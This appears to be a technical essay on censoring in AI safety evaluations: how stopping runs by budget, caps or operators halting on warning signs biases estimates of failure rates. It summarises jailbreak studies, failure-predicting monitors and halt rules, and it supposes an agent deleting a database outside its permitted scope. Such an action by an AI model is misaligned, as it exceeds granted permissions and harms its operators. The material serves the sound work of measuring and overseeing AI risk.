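The observed hazard is 10% at every step, the same as the true hazard, so the identifiability condition holds and the estimated survival curve is correct. The constant-sum property also holds. At step 3 the tester sees 63 of 81 failures, or 77.8%, and the earlier stops contribute 0.10/0.90 + 0.09/0.81, or 22.2%, which add up to 100%. But the representativity condition fails, because the erratic runs have twice the normal risk at step 3 and the dull ones have none.

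Overgaard and Hansen's example is more abstract but relies on the same sort of cancellation. On a clock that runs from 0 to 1, every subject stopped at 0.2 has the event by 0.8, compared with 75% of all subjects who last past 0.2, and the estimated curve is still right. Testers should not count on this happening. Identifiability is enough to estimate the risk of the system as a whole, but Overgaard and Hansen show that predicting what will happen to the particular runs still going requires representativity. After step 1 in the table, the survival curve implies that 19% of the 800 remaining runs will fail by step 3 if nobody stops them. The correct figure is 17.9%, because the 800 include the dull runs.

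Of the four forms of identifiability, status-independent observation is probably the easiest to check against a real stopping rule. The tester can ask whether runs that were about to fail were less likely than others to still be under observation. The alert operator from the discussion of Guan's proof, who halts half of the runs that are about to fail, violates this condition because only 10 of the 20 runs that would have failed are still under observation, compared with 990 of all 1,000 runs.

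### The log score one step at a time

The log score needs no more than the identifiability condition. This is easy to see if we split the penalty for a run into a separate penalty for each step that the tester watched. Let $q_j(t)$ be the forecast hazard of event $j$ at step $t$, and $q(t)$ the forecast hazard of any event. The forecast probability of a whole record is a product of hazards and their complements, so its logarithm is a sum. For a run last observed at step $y$,

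$$\text{score}=\sum_{t\le y}\ell_t,\qquad \ell_t=\begin{cases}-\log q_j(t) & \text{if event } j \text{ happened at step } t\\[2pt] -\log\big(1-q(t)\big) & \text{if nothing happened at step } t\end{cases}$$

With the earlier forecast of 0.02 for failure and 0.10 for any event, each step without an event adds 0.105 to the score and a failure adds 3.91. A run that fails at step 3 therefore scores 0.105 + 0.105 + 3.91 = 4.12, as before.

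For the average over many runs, let $m(t)$ be the share of runs under observation at step $t$. Let $\tilde h_j(t)$ be the share of those that have event $j$ at that step, and $\tilde h(t)$ the share that have any event. The expected score is

$$\sum_t m(t)\Big[-\sum_j \tilde h_j(t)\log q_j(t)-\big(1-\tilde h(t)\big)\log\big(1-q(t)\big)\Big]$$

Each square bracket is the standard log score for a single step with a few possible outcomes. Whatever the stopping rule, it is lowest only when the forecast hazards equal the observed ones. Under the identifiability condition, the observed hazards equal the true hazards, so the true forecast has the lowest expected score. If the condition fails at some step, as it does with the alert operator, the best-scoring forecast there is the observed hazard, which differs from the true one.

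A forecaster who distinguishes between kinds of run needs the condition to hold within each kind. It does in the lottery example, where the log score rewards forecasts of 6% for hard tasks and 2% for easy ones. But the condition fails there for a forecaster who gives one figure for all tasks, and the score rewards a forecast of 2.7%. The condition can also fail within the kinds but hold for the campaign as a whole, if the errors cancel. So whether stopping is non-informative depends partly on how detailed the forecast is.

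Splitting the score by step also explains why completed runs don't bias an estimate of the failure hazard. Beyersmann and colleagues prove that one can treat a competing event, such as completion, as censoring when estimating a hazard, because the event is already part of the run's history and calling it censoring adds no information. This is why the hazard estimate in the twenty-step example stayed at the correct value of 0.02 even with completions censored.

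### What weighted scores need in addition

A weighted score can recover the correct 4% in the lottery example even for a forecaster who doesn't know which tasks are hard. A hard run had a one-in-five chance of escaping the lottery, so each of the 6 observed failures on hard tasks counts as 5. Adding the 10 failures on easy tasks gives 40 in 1,000. The tester needs the identifiability condition to hold within each kind of run, as before, and needs the correct chance of escaping for each kind.

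The definition of "each kind" has to account for everything that affects both stopping and failure. Røysland (2011), in *A martingale approach to continuous-time marginal structural models*, explains this requirement for medical studies that use weights to correct for patients who drop out. The method assumes that researchers have measured every process that influences both dropout and the event. If patients drop out because they feel ill, and nobody measured how ill they felt, the weights can't correct for their absence.

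Weighting also requires positivity, meaning that every kind of run must have some chance of being observed up to the time being scored. If the tester had stopped all 500 hard runs, there would have been no hard runs left to weight. A chance that is merely small causes trouble too. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds* promises that, say, 90% of prompts will last at least as long as predicted, but the promise has a margin of error that grows with the largest weight, $\gamma$:

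$$\sqrt{\frac{2\gamma^2+5}{n}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of prompts used for calibration and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With 10,000 prompts and $\delta$ = 0.1, the margin is 4 percentage points if no weight exceeds 1, 11 points if the largest is 5, and 22 points if it is 10. The paper's method therefore limits the largest weight when assigning the caps. Because the tester assigns the caps, the tester knows the correct weights exactly, which medical researchers rarely do.

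Ignorable stopping doesn't guarantee positivity. Commenges and Gégout-Petit describe a study in which researchers look at the data halfway through, estimate each subject's risk, and from then on follow only those above some threshold. This stopping is ignorable, even if the model behind the estimates is wrong, because the decision uses only observed data. The log score can use every step the researchers observed. But a weighted score for the end of the study has no data from that point for the low-risk subjects, since nobody followed any of them that far.

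### Why the records can't confirm the assumption

Tsiatis (1975) proved, in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, that non-informative censoring can't be tested from the data alone. The paper considers an animal exposed to several causes of death. For each cause, there is an age at which the animal would die if that were the only cause, but we observe only the earliest of these ages and the cause it belongs to. Stopping can be treated as one of the causes. For an evaluation run, the ages are then the time at which the run would fail and the time at which the tester would stop it.

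Tsiatis showed that for any pattern of dependence between the times at which each cause would kill a subject, there is a set of independent times that produces exactly the same data. Each independent time has the observed hazard of its cause. Because a hazard describes only subjects who have so far survived every cause, the independent times generate the same deaths from the same causes at the same ages. The two sets differ only in what would have happened after the observed deaths, which the data don't include.

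The error can be large. In Tsiatis's example, the probability that the first time exceeds $t_1$ and the second exceeds $t_2$ is

$$\exp(-0.1\,t_1-0.2\,t_2-\delta\,t_1t_2)$$

where $\delta$ now sets the strength of the dependence. Let the first be the failure time and the second the stopping time. If nobody stopped any runs, the probability of lasting 8 units of time without failing would be $e^{-0.8}$, or 44.9%. With $\delta$ = 0.02, an analyst who assumes independence gets 23.7%, however many runs there are. The runs that would have lasted longest tend to be stopped early, and the analyst judges the system by the rest. If there were no dependence, the same calculation would be correct.

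Tsiatis also criticizes researchers who assume independence and are satisfied when the fitted model matches the data. A match is no evidence of independence, because an independent model that matches always exists. In the alert operator example, the records would look the same if the operator had picked 10 runs at random from a campaign with a true hazard of 1%.

Overgaard and Hansen extend the result to runs with several types of event, and conclude that any evidence for either of their conditions must come from outside the records. They illustrate this with a population register that loses track of people who emigrate. We can't use the register alone to refute the idea that everyone has an emigration date independent of their date of death, but we can reject it because we know that nobody emigrates after dying.

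Strong assumptions about the form of the model can partly resolve non-identifiability. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) establishes conditions under which data on subjects' characteristics make the model identifiable, provided that those characteristics affect the hazards or the event times in a specified way. The tester would then have to defend the specified form, which is hardly easier than defending non-informative censoring. *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* (2026) still calls non-identifiability a crux. It shows that a model in which all of a subject's characteristics act through a single index is robust to an unknown form of dependent censoring. This may help identify which features of a prompt matter, but a score requires the level of risk.

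The case for non-informative censoring therefore has to come from how the runs were stopped. Medical researchers already argue this way. *How real is the random censorship model in medical studies?* states that no statistical test of independence could exist, then defends the assumption by describing the usual procedure, in which patients join at random times and the study closes on a fixed date. AI testers are often in a better position to make this argument, because they wrote the stopping rule or can read the code that applied it. If the procedure leaves the assumption in doubt, a sensitivity analysis can show how much the results depend on it.

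### Three questions about a stopping rule

Whether censoring is non-informative depends on what information the person or program used to decide when to stop the run. If a lottery or a step count fixed in advance determined the stop, the stopping time is independent of the failure time. If an operator read the transcript, the stop may depend on anything in it, including signs of failure that no monitor picked up.

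The records must include the information the operator used to decide whether to stop a run, for the runs that continued as well as for those that stopped. A note saying "halted, looked suspicious" is not enough, because the analyst can't tell from it which other runs looked just as suspicious but continued. A monitor's score at every step of every run would be a sufficient record if the operator used nothing else, but the forecast or the weights must also use that score for the stopping to be ignorable.

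Every kind of run must have had some chance of continuing. If operators halt every run with a high monitor score, even perfect records can't show what such runs would have done next. Letting a random one in ten of them continue would be enough for weighting, although each would count as ten runs and the estimate would be noisy. If runs have a fixed cap, the requirement can't be met for forecasts past it, because no run continues that far.

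## Runs stopped by budget

When a run stops because the money ran out, the reason for stopping may be unrelated to the model, depending on how the tester divided the money between runs and in what unit.

### The same cap for every run

The simplest rule allows every run the same number of attempts, which was ten in Topol's study. Topol took 20 prompts from each of three categories of HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and repeated each one word for word. A larger model judged the answers and counted one as a failure if it contained specific, usable steps, even when the tested model had refused the overall request.

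| Model | Prompts | Failures, attempts 1–5 | Failures, attempts 6–10 | Survival at attempt 5 | Survival at attempt 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 60 | 26 | 5 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60 | 5 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60 | 2 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The censoring is harmless because the cap was constant. No run stopped before attempt ten without a failure, so the Kaplan–Meier curve up to that point is the share of prompts that had not yet produced a failure.

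Researchers can still mishandle stopped runs. Topol reports a median time to failure of 2 attempts for both Phi-3 Mini and Llama 3.2. But 90% of the prompts had not worked on Llama 3.2 by the cap of ten attempts, so its median must be higher than ten. For Phi-3 Mini, the survival curve first drops below one half between attempts six and ten. The figure of 2 appears to be the median among only the prompts that worked, which ignores the stopped runs.

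Judging errors may matter more than the cap in this study. On a separate set of 749 labelled cases, the judge disagreed with human labels 17.1% of the time, and Topol doesn't report how many of those disagreements were false alarms. Even if a model never failed, a judge that wrongly flagged 1% of refusals would end 9.6% of runs by attempt ten, which is about the same as Llama 3.2's failure rate.

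When runs are capped at ten attempts, nothing after the tenth can be scored. If two forecasters agree about the first ten attempts, but one thinks that a prompt that has failed ten times will never work and the other is certain that it will work on the eleventh, Guan's score gives both the same penalty on every run. Guan states that the true distribution is the only best-scoring forecast for any distribution of stopping times. This is slightly too strong, because with a fixed cap the score is strictly proper only up to the cap. Jonkers and colleagues explicitly limit their proof that the best forecast matches the truth to the times that can be observed under censoring.

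Extrapolation doesn't solve this. On Phi-3 Mini, 26 of 60 prompts worked within five attempts, but only 5 of the remaining 34 worked in the next five. Survival at attempt 20 would be 35% if the later pace continued and 16% if the earlier pace returned. Topol suggests that the model's safeguards weaken during the first six attempts, but a mixture of easy and hard prompts would produce the same pattern even if the model didn't change, because the easy prompts drop out first. In that case the risk would probably keep falling, and even the 35% estimate would be too low.

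Testers can lower a limit after a run has ended, but they can't raise it. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report on tests that government AI institutes ran on two unnamed models, using hacking challenges and limits of 2.5 or 5 million tokens. They used the finished runs to calculate what the success rate would have been under smaller limits, starting at 10,000 tokens. This works because the first part of a run is the same whatever the limit, unless the agent knows its limit and paces itself.

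### No failures before the cap

If no run fails, the estimated risk is zero, which nobody should take literally. A more useful figure is the highest risk that is still compatible with the result. If each of $n$ independent runs fails before the cap with probability $p$, the chance of a clean campaign is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1% after 300 runs with no failures, and 13.9% after 20. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that a tester needs 299 clean prompts to have less than a 5% chance of passing a system with a 1% failure rate. Kaur traces the idea to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

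The limit applies only to failure before the cap, so 300 clean runs of 20 steps put no limit on the risk at step 21. The limit also assumes that the tester ran only one campaign, rather than repeating campaigns until one was clean.

Independence is the assumption that testers are most likely to get wrong. In Topol's "general harm" category, none of the 20 prompts worked on Qwen3-4B in ten attempts each. These results should be counted as 20 prompts, because attempts with the same prompt may not be independent. The resulting limit of 13.9% applies to the share of prompts that would work within ten attempts. Counting 200 separate trials would give a limit of 1.5% per attempt, which could be far too low. If one prompt in ten in this category worked every time, the average risk per attempt would be 10%, yet a random sample of 20 prompts would miss every such prompt 12% of the time.

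Putting a limit of one in 100,000 on the risk of a rare harm takes about 300,000 clean runs, which is impractical. Kaur also asks how well a clean result separates a given failure rate from half that rate. With 520 prompts, a clean result is 0.07 times as likely at a rate of 1% as at 0.5%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate, but it is 0.77 times as likely at 0.1% as at 0.05%, which is hardly any evidence. Kaur recommends looking for attacks that better separate safe from unsafe models. If an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one clean attempt provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean ordinary prompts do when comparing 0.1% with 0.05%.

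### Caps set for each prompt in advance

Giving every prompt the same sample cap wastes money if some prompts fail within a few samples and others need thousands. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues dealt with this in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* by choosing each prompt's cap before sampling that prompt.

They define the time to unsafe sampling for a prompt as

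$$T=\min\{j\ge 1: Y^j=1\}$$

where $Y^j$ is 1 if an automatic checker labels the $j$-th answer unsafe. Their example is a request for a joke that would make the user's grandfather laugh, which may produce several harmless jokes before one that demeans a minority. If the answers are independent, $T$ is just another way of expressing the chance that one answer is unsafe. The definition also covers cases where each answer depends on earlier ones, as when an attacker keeps revising the request.

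The aim is to predict, before any sampling, a number of answers that 90% of new prompts will get through safely. A statistical model makes a first guess for each prompt. The researchers then measure how often failures come before the guess on other prompts, and shift all the guesses up or down to correct them. This check takes the most sampling, because confirming that a prompt lasts 400 samples requires drawing all 400.

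For each prompt in the check, Davidov and colleagues toss a weighted coin. With probability $\pi_i$ they sample the prompt up to its predicted bound, and otherwise they don't sample it at all. They estimate the share of prompts that fail too early as

$$\hat\alpha=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{1}{\pi_i}\,\mathbb 1\{\text{prompt } i \text{ was sampled and failed before its bound}\}$$

The coin's probability depends only on the prompts, so the cap is independent of the failure time given the prompt, and the researchers know the weights exactly.

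They choose the probabilities to keep the average weight low, because a higher average makes the estimate noisier. When the budget is too small to sample everything, this makes $\pi_i$ inversely proportional to the square root of the predicted bound, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose half the prompts have a bound of 100 samples, half have a bound of 400, and the budget allows an average of 100 samples per prompt. The best probabilities are then 2/3 and 1/3, with weights of 1.5 and 3. The researchers' naive baseline draws every prompt's cap from the same geometric distribution. At the same average budget, only 1.8% of its caps would reach 400, so each 400-sample prompt with such a cap would have a weight of 55.

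Under the coverage theorem, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of new prompts that last to their bound is at least the target minus the margin of error described earlier. This holds for any language model and any budget, even if the first guesses are inaccurate, as long as new prompts come from the same distribution as the old ones.

One experiment used 100,000 artificial prompts. For 90% of them, the chance of an unsafe answer was between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, and for the rest it was between one in a million and one in 100,000. The average budget ranged from 10 to 1,200 samples per prompt. Over 20 repetitions, the optimized method stayed close to the 90% target at every budget. The naive baseline was well below the target at small budgets and above it at large ones.

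The other experiment used 99,442 sentence openings from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset. A small model, Llama 3.2 1B, completed them about 30 million times, and an automatic classifier labelled each completion as toxic or not. The optimized method again came close to 90%, while the uncorrected guesses were too cautious and the naive baseline gave invalid bounds at small budgets.

These results are better than the theorem guarantees. The artificial experiment had 45,000 prompts for the check and a largest weight of 10, so with $\delta$ = 0.1 the margin is 10 percentage points and the guaranteed coverage is 80%. For the real prompts, with a largest weight of 2, the margin is about 4 points.

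Positivity also limits the bounds here. To keep the largest weight at 2, the method can't set any bound above twice the average budget, so with an average of 10 samples per prompt, even the safest prompt gets a bound of at most 20. This restriction is sensible because it avoids claims about times that hardly any prompt reached, but it means a low bound may reflect a small budget rather than a dangerous prompt. The guarantee is also an average over all prompts, so it doesn't ensure that 90% of the prompts with the highest bounds will last as long as predicted.

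The all-or-nothing coin suits this check because a prompt stopped at 200 samples can't confirm a bound of 400. Guan's score would use all 200 samples. A tester can therefore use partial runs to compare forecasters with the log score, if the forecasters also saw whatever determined the caps.

### Whether a cap may react to the answers

Davidov and colleagues rule out changing a prompt's budget in response to its answers. Their guarantee depends on this rule because a weight of $1/\pi_i$ is correct only if a prompt that is going to fail has the same chance of being sampled to its bound as one that isn't. Suppose a tester starts sampling a prompt with a bound of 400 but stops at 200 if the answers look bland. A prompt that would have produced bland answers and then an unsafe one at sample 300 never counts as a failure, and the weights don't correct for this. The estimated share of early failures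 is then too low, which makes the published bounds too long.

Guan's score is valid for more kinds of stopping. It requires the prompts still under observation to have the true hazard at each step. If the answers to a prompt are independent, the next answer has the same chance of being unsafe whatever the earlier ones looked like. The remaining prompts therefore still have their true hazards, whether the tester stopped out of boredom or because the answers were bland or alarming. The log score will then favour a forecaster who gives the correct probability for each prompt.

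This fails if the forecaster can't tell the prompts apart. Suppose half the prompts have a 1% chance of an unsafe answer per sample and half have a 5% chance. Near misses are five times as common as unsafe answers, and the tester drops each prompt at its first near miss. The tester then drops the riskier prompts much sooner. At the tenth sample, the hazard among the remaining prompts is 1.3%, compared with 2.6% without the rule. A forecaster who gives one figure for all prompts scores best by understating the risk. Independence also fails in a conversation, where one answer affects the next, so a near miss can signal a higher risk of an unsafe answer even for a single known prompt.

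The ban is therefore stricter than the log score requires, but it is a good default for anyone who doesn't want to argue about independence. Even a weighted estimate wouldn't need the ban if the tester randomized every decision to continue. For example, the tester could toss a fair coin for each bland prompt at sample 200 and double the weight of the prompts that continue. The published theorem doesn't cover this design, but the weights would be correct because the chance of continuing would depend only on things the tester had recorded.

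### A cap in tokens and a clock in turns

A cap that is the same for every run can still cause problems if it is measured in a different unit from the failure times. Suppose each of 1,000 agent runs is capped at 20,000 tokens, and the tester wants to know the risk of failure by turn 20. Half of the runs are wordy and half are terse.

| | Wordy runs | Terse runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per turn | 4,000 | 1,000 | – |
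| Hazard per turn | 0.05 | 0.01 | – |
| Last turn before the cap | 5 | 20 | – |
| Failure by turn 5 | 22.6% | 4.9% | 13.8% |
| Failure by turn 20 if nothing stopped the run | 64.2% | 18.2% | 41.2% |
| Failure by 20,000 tokens | 22.6% | 18.2% | 20.4% |

The pooled Kaplan–Meier estimate is correct through turn 5, which 86.2% of runs survive. The cap then removes every wordy run, so the estimate applies the terse runs' risk to all runs. The terse runs have a 0.99¹⁵, or 86.0%, chance of surviving the next 15 turns. Multiplying the two gives 74.2% survival, so the estimated risk is 25.8% instead of 41.2%, an error that more runs would not correct.

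Separate curves for wordy and terse runs show the problem, because the wordy curve ends at turn 5, but they don't solve it. Weighting can't solve it either, since no wordy run reaches turn 6. The data are consistent with anything from no further failures among the wordy runs to failure in all of them, so the campaign's risk by turn 20 could be anywhere between 20.4% and 59.1%. Assuming that the wordy runs' hazard stays at 0.05 gives the right answer here only because the example was built that way. In practice, an agent's hazard might fall or rise after turn 5.

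More data would fill the gap. Giving a random tenth of the wordy runs 80,000 tokens each would have used at most 3 million extra tokens, in a campaign with a budget of 20 million.

Measuring time to failure in tokens is simpler. Every run then has the same cap, so the risk of failure by 20,000 tokens, 20.4%, needs no correction. The two kinds of run also have much more similar hazards, about 1.3% and 1% per thousand tokens. The 20.4% figure is the right one if the agent will have a token limit in use, but it doesn't give the risk of failure by 20 turns.

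In practice, a token limit can stop one model's runs far more often than another's. On the harder of two sets of challenges, Seah and colleagues found that Model E hit the 2.5-million-token limit in about 81% of its unsuccessful runs, compared with 19% for Model F. Model F usually ended its unsuccessful runs long before the limit by calling a tool for giving up. If the institutes had been counting unsafe acts per turn, most of Model E's unsuccessful runs would have been censored, while most of Model F's would have ended in a competing event.

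Doubling the limit hardly raised Model E's success rate, and Seah and colleagues conclude that the limit did not cause its failures. Their conclusion about task success doesn't carry over to safety, because an agent that is stuck for another 2.5 million tokens has more opportunities to do something it shouldn't, even if it is no more likely to finish the task.

Sorting runs into wordy and terse also assumes that each run uses tokens at a steady rate per turn. If an agent writes a long plan just before it oversteps its limits, a token cap will tend to stop runs shortly before they fail, and averages over whole runs won't reveal this. Testers should record the token count at every turn so they can at least see whether turns get longer before failures.

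### A shared budget that moves between runs

Testers can also shift a shared budget during a campaign toward the kinds of task that produce more failures. This can be a sensible use of money and still make the system look more dangerous than it is. Suppose half of a campaign's tasks involve browsing, with a hazard of 0.05 per turn, and half involve coding, with a hazard of 0.01. The first runs are all capped at ten turns. When browsing tasks fail more often, the tester raises the cap to 20 for later browsing runs and keeps it at ten for coding runs. The true risk by turn 20 is again 41.2%, but the pooled Kaplan–Meier estimate is 55.0%, because only browsing runs are observed past turn ten.

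The separate hazards for browsing and coding are still correct, each for its own kind of task, because the tester based each cap on the results of other runs and never on what was happening in the run itself. In *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026) build a method called PROBE on this distinction. Tasks arrive one at a time, and PROBE predicts an upper bound on how many steps the agent will need to succeed. They use it to time success, but note that the same approach could time unsafe behaviour.

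PROBE uses the results of all earlier tasks to choose a probability of running the next task up to its predicted bound. If the task loses the draw, the method gives it no budget. The formal assumption is

$$C_t\perp T_t\mid X_t,R_t,\mathcal D_{t-1}$$

where $C_t$ is the cap for task $t$, $T_t$ its event time, $X_t$ its recorded features, $R_t$ the number of steps that a user had already run, and $\mathcal D_{t-1}$ the history of earlier tasks. The cap may depend on anything in the history, but not on how this task is going to turn out. Moving money in this way would invalidate the theorem of Davidov and colleagues, which also requires the caps and failure times of different prompts to be independent of one another. Maor Lotan and colleagues therefore use a proof that takes the tasks in order and treats the past as given at each one.

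The method also sets a minimum probability of running any task to its bound, so that no kind of task disappears from the data. The guaranteed coverage is the target minus several terms, one of which depends mainly on the number of tasks and this minimum probability. With 1,000 tasks and a 10% chance that the guarantee fails, that term alone is 21.5 percentage points if the minimum is 10%, and 9.7 if it is 50%. In experiments on software repair, document retrieval and instruction following, coverage came close to the 90% target, so the theorem is probably pessimistic. A second theorem shows that the method keeps average expected spending within the budget.

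PROBE can also follow up runs that somebody else stopped. Maor Lotan and colleagues imagine an employee who abandons an agent's task halfway. The company then continues some of these abandoned runs in a sandbox. If it picks them at random with known probabilities, the employee's reason for stopping doesn't matter. The experiments didn't test this, because the researchers assumed that no user had run any of the tasks beforehand.

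Medical researchers have a related problem when they use a trial's early results to change how they assign incoming patients to treatments. *Adaptive Experimentation for Censored Survival Outcomes* (2026) points out that such trials may act on observed survival without accounting for how censoring affects the information they gather. In an AI campaign, the early results are mostly quick failures, because slow ones haven't happened yet. A tester who moves the budget towards the tasks that fail first may therefore end up with few long runs of tasks that take longer to fail.

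The other danger is that a tester may stop one run because of another's result, which can reveal something about the stopped run that the forecaster doesn't know. Suppose ten runs share a prompt, and the tester moves the money elsewhere after the first failure. The other nine then stop early, and this happens most often on the most dangerous prompts. A forecaster with a separate estimate for each prompt can still use the shortened runs, as long as runs are independent given the prompt. A single estimate for all prompts doesn't account for the remaining runs coming increasingly from safer prompts, so the log score favours an estimate that is too low.

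## Runs stopped on a warning sign

An operator who halts a run because the agent is behaving suspiciously is deliberately stopping it when failure seems likely, so the stopping time depends on the failure time. The better the operator is at spotting trouble, the more impending failures go unrecorded and the safer the system looks.

### Halted at the failure or just before it

A run that an operator halts because failure looks likely is censored. A run that is stopped at its first unsafe output counts as a failure, no matter who stopped it. Many runs end this way, because a tester who is timing the first unsafe output has no reason to continue past it.

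In an agent evaluation, the same tool call can lead to a censored run or a failure. METR's guide to watching live runs describes a setting that holds selected tool calls until a person approves them, rejects them or terminates the run. UK AISI's *Changelog* for Inspect lists, from September 2026, a checkpoint after the call has run, where a reviewer sees the call with its result and then continues or terminates the run. Suppose an agent tries to delete a database outside its permitted scope, and the tester counts a failure when such an action takes effect. The run is censored if a person terminates it at the approval stage, but it is a failure if a reviewer terminates it at the second checkpoint, because the database has already been deleted. A tester who counts attempts would record a failure in both cases.

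Inspect, UK AISI's software, logs each review decision as a separate event. But when an operator cancels a run by hand, Inspect writes the same log entry whether or not the failure had already happened, so somebody has to read the transcript to find out. A warning-based stop can also appear in the log as a budget stop. METR notes that time spent waiting for a tool call to be approved counts toward a run's time limit. If only risky tools need approval, the runs that use them are the most likely to hit the limit while waiting.

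### A thousand prompts

Suppose a tester sends each of 1,000 prompts to a model repeatedly. Half of the prompts are fragile, with a 0.20 chance of an unsafe answer per attempt, and half are robust, with a 0.02 chance. On the first attempt, 100 fragile and 10 robust prompts fail, which leaves 400 and 490. If no runs were stopped, an average of 80 more fragile and 9.8 more robust prompts would fail on the second attempt. The true risk of failure by attempt 2 is 20.0%, and the true hazard at attempt 2 is 89.8/890, or 0.101.

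Now suppose an operator reads the first answers, dislikes the look of some of them, and halts 200 of the 400 surviving fragile prompts. The second attempt then covers 690 prompts, of which 49.8 fail, so the observed hazard is 0.072. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of survival is

$$\hat S(2)=\left(1-\frac{110}{1000}\right)\left(1-\frac{49.8}{690}\right)=0.826$$

and the estimated risk is 17.4%. If the operator halts all 400 surviving fragile prompts, only robust ones remain and the estimate falls to 12.8%.

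The estimator in effect assumes that the 200 halted prompts would have failed at the same 7.2% rate as the prompts that continued, which comes to about 14 failures, but 40 of them would have failed. The missing 26 failures account for all of the 2.6-point error. The error grows as the campaign continues, even if the operator halts no more prompts. By attempt 10, the true risk is 53.8%, while Kaplan–Meier gives 43.8% if the operator halted half of the surviving fragile prompts and 25.8% if the operator halted all of them.

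Guan's log score goes wrong in the same way. With half of the fragile prompts halted, a forecast that puts the hazard at attempt 2 at 0.072 has an expected loss of 0.259 per run at risk, while the true value of 0.101 has a higher expected loss of 0.264. Over 690 runs the difference adds up to about 3.4, so the results are typically about 30 times as probable under the wrong forecast as under the right one. In a larger campaign, the advantage of the wrong forecast would grow. Without any halts, the true forecast would have had the lower expected loss, at 0.327 against 0.333.

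A forecaster who could tell fragile prompts from robust ones would avoid this bias, as long as the operator chose at random which of the fragile runs to stop. But operators rarely react only to the type of prompt. In a long conversation or an agent run, they react to what has just happened. If that leads them to stop the runs closest to failing, the hazard among the remaining fragile runs will also be too low.

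Halting on warnings can also distort a comparison between models. Suppose two models have the hazards in the example, but one tends to hedge before it fails and the other fails without warning. The operator halts half of the first model's surviving fragile runs and none of the second's. The estimated failure probability is then 17.4% for the first model and 20.0% for the second, though both would be equally likely to fail if no runs were halted.

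In some medical studies, the patients researchers lose track of are the ones at highest risk. *Effect of right censoring bias on survival analysis* (2020) cites a study of head and neck cancer in which estimated ten-year survival fell from 46% to 28.2% after the researchers updated their information on patients lost to follow-up.

### How well warning signs predict failure

If an operator's suspicions were unrelated to later failures, stopping runs because of them would be no worse than stopping runs at random. The size of the problem therefore depends on how well the operator can predict failures.

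*Time-To-Inconsistency* gives the most detailed evidence for conversations, covering 36,951 turns with nine models. Each conversation starts with a question that the model answers correctly, followed by up to eight messages that press it to change its answer, for example by asking whether it is sure or by claiming expertise. The first wrong answer counts as a failure. A wrong answer is a minor failure, but many jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety training) also succeed because the model gives in to pressure.

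The strongest predictor of failure was an abrupt change in meaning from one user message to the next. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, each one-unit increase in this measure multiplied the estimated hazard by about 4.7. In a second type of model, which describes effects on time instead of on the hazard, the expected time to failure was about 15% of what it would otherwise be. An operator could see this warning sign before the AI replied, because it appears in the tester's messages.

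The results on gradual change are harder to interpret. The study estimates that cumulative drift, the sum of all these changes so far, is protective, lengthening the time to failure by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6. But it also classes the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift as high-risk, and their median survival was only 4.2 turns, against 7.8 or more for low-risk ones. The protective effect may be an artefact, because longer conversations have more time to accumulate drift.

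The study also used one of its models as a monitor, which raised an alert when the predicted risk over the next two turns was high. On 140 test conversations, it raised an alert before the failure in 76% of the 88 that failed, with a median lead of two turns, and raised one in 19% of the 52 that did not fail. Nobody acted on the alerts, so we can work out what a tester would have seen by halting each conversation at its first alert. About 67 of the 88 failures would have gone unseen, and about 10 of the 52 safe conversations would have been cut short, leaving 21 failures and 42 conversations that reached the end. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the failure rate would be between 15%, if all the halts came after the last observed failure, and 33%, if they all came before the first, compared with a true rate of 63%.

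A live monitor might do worse than this. The model behind the alerts uses aggregate drift statistics for each conversation, and if these included later turns, they would partly reveal how long the conversation had lasted. A closely related model in the study has a suspiciously perfect Brier score of 0.000 at turn eight. Either information from later turns leaked into its inputs, or the scoring gave zero weight to conversations that reached the limit, so only failures counted.

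In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) looked for warning signs within a single answer. They ran three kinds of jailbreak on four open models, with 720 harmful requests in total. At each token, they compared the model's scores for words typical of refusing, such as "Sorry", with its scores for words typical of complying, such as "Sure". The time at which refusal words first scored higher predicted whether the jailbreak would succeed, with an AUC of 0.784. (AUC measures how well a signal separates two groups; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) They then used this signal in a halt rule. If refusal words had not scored higher within five tokens, the rule stopped the answer and substituted a standard refusal. The share of jailbreaks that succeeded fell from 39.6% to 13.1%.

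That drop is not further evidence that the signal predicts failure, because the rule uses the same crossing time as the diagnostic. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the two are not independent. A halt rule can also cut failures sharply by stopping nearly every run, even if its signal predicts nothing. Under one attack on the model Qwen, the crossing time had an AUC of 0.519, close to chance, yet the attack's success rate fell from 76.7% to 8.3%. The rule stopped 41 of the 46 successful jailbreaks, and because the signal was so uninformative, it probably stopped most of the 14 unsuccessful attempts too.

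This would be the benign case for censoring, because a rule that halts successes and failures at the same rate leaves few runs to analyse but doesn't bias them. The same attack on Llama had an AUC of 0.987, so halting there would remove almost only the runs that were going to fail. Across all 720 requests, the rule stopped 191 of the 285 successful jailbreaks. A tester who dropped the halted answers would get the correct success rate of 39.6% only if the rule had also stopped two-thirds of the 435 unsuccessful attempts. If it had stopped none of them, the estimate would be 17.8%. Knowing the model and the attack removes only some of the dependence between halting and outcome, since the AUC within each combination of the two averaged 0.679.

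Evidence from agents supports the same conclusion but is weaker. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found that most transcripts already contained evidence that would have justified stopping. The problem was detected in only a third of the runs. Because every run in the sample failed, we can't tell how often the same evidence appears in successful runs.

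### Abandoning runs that look hopeless

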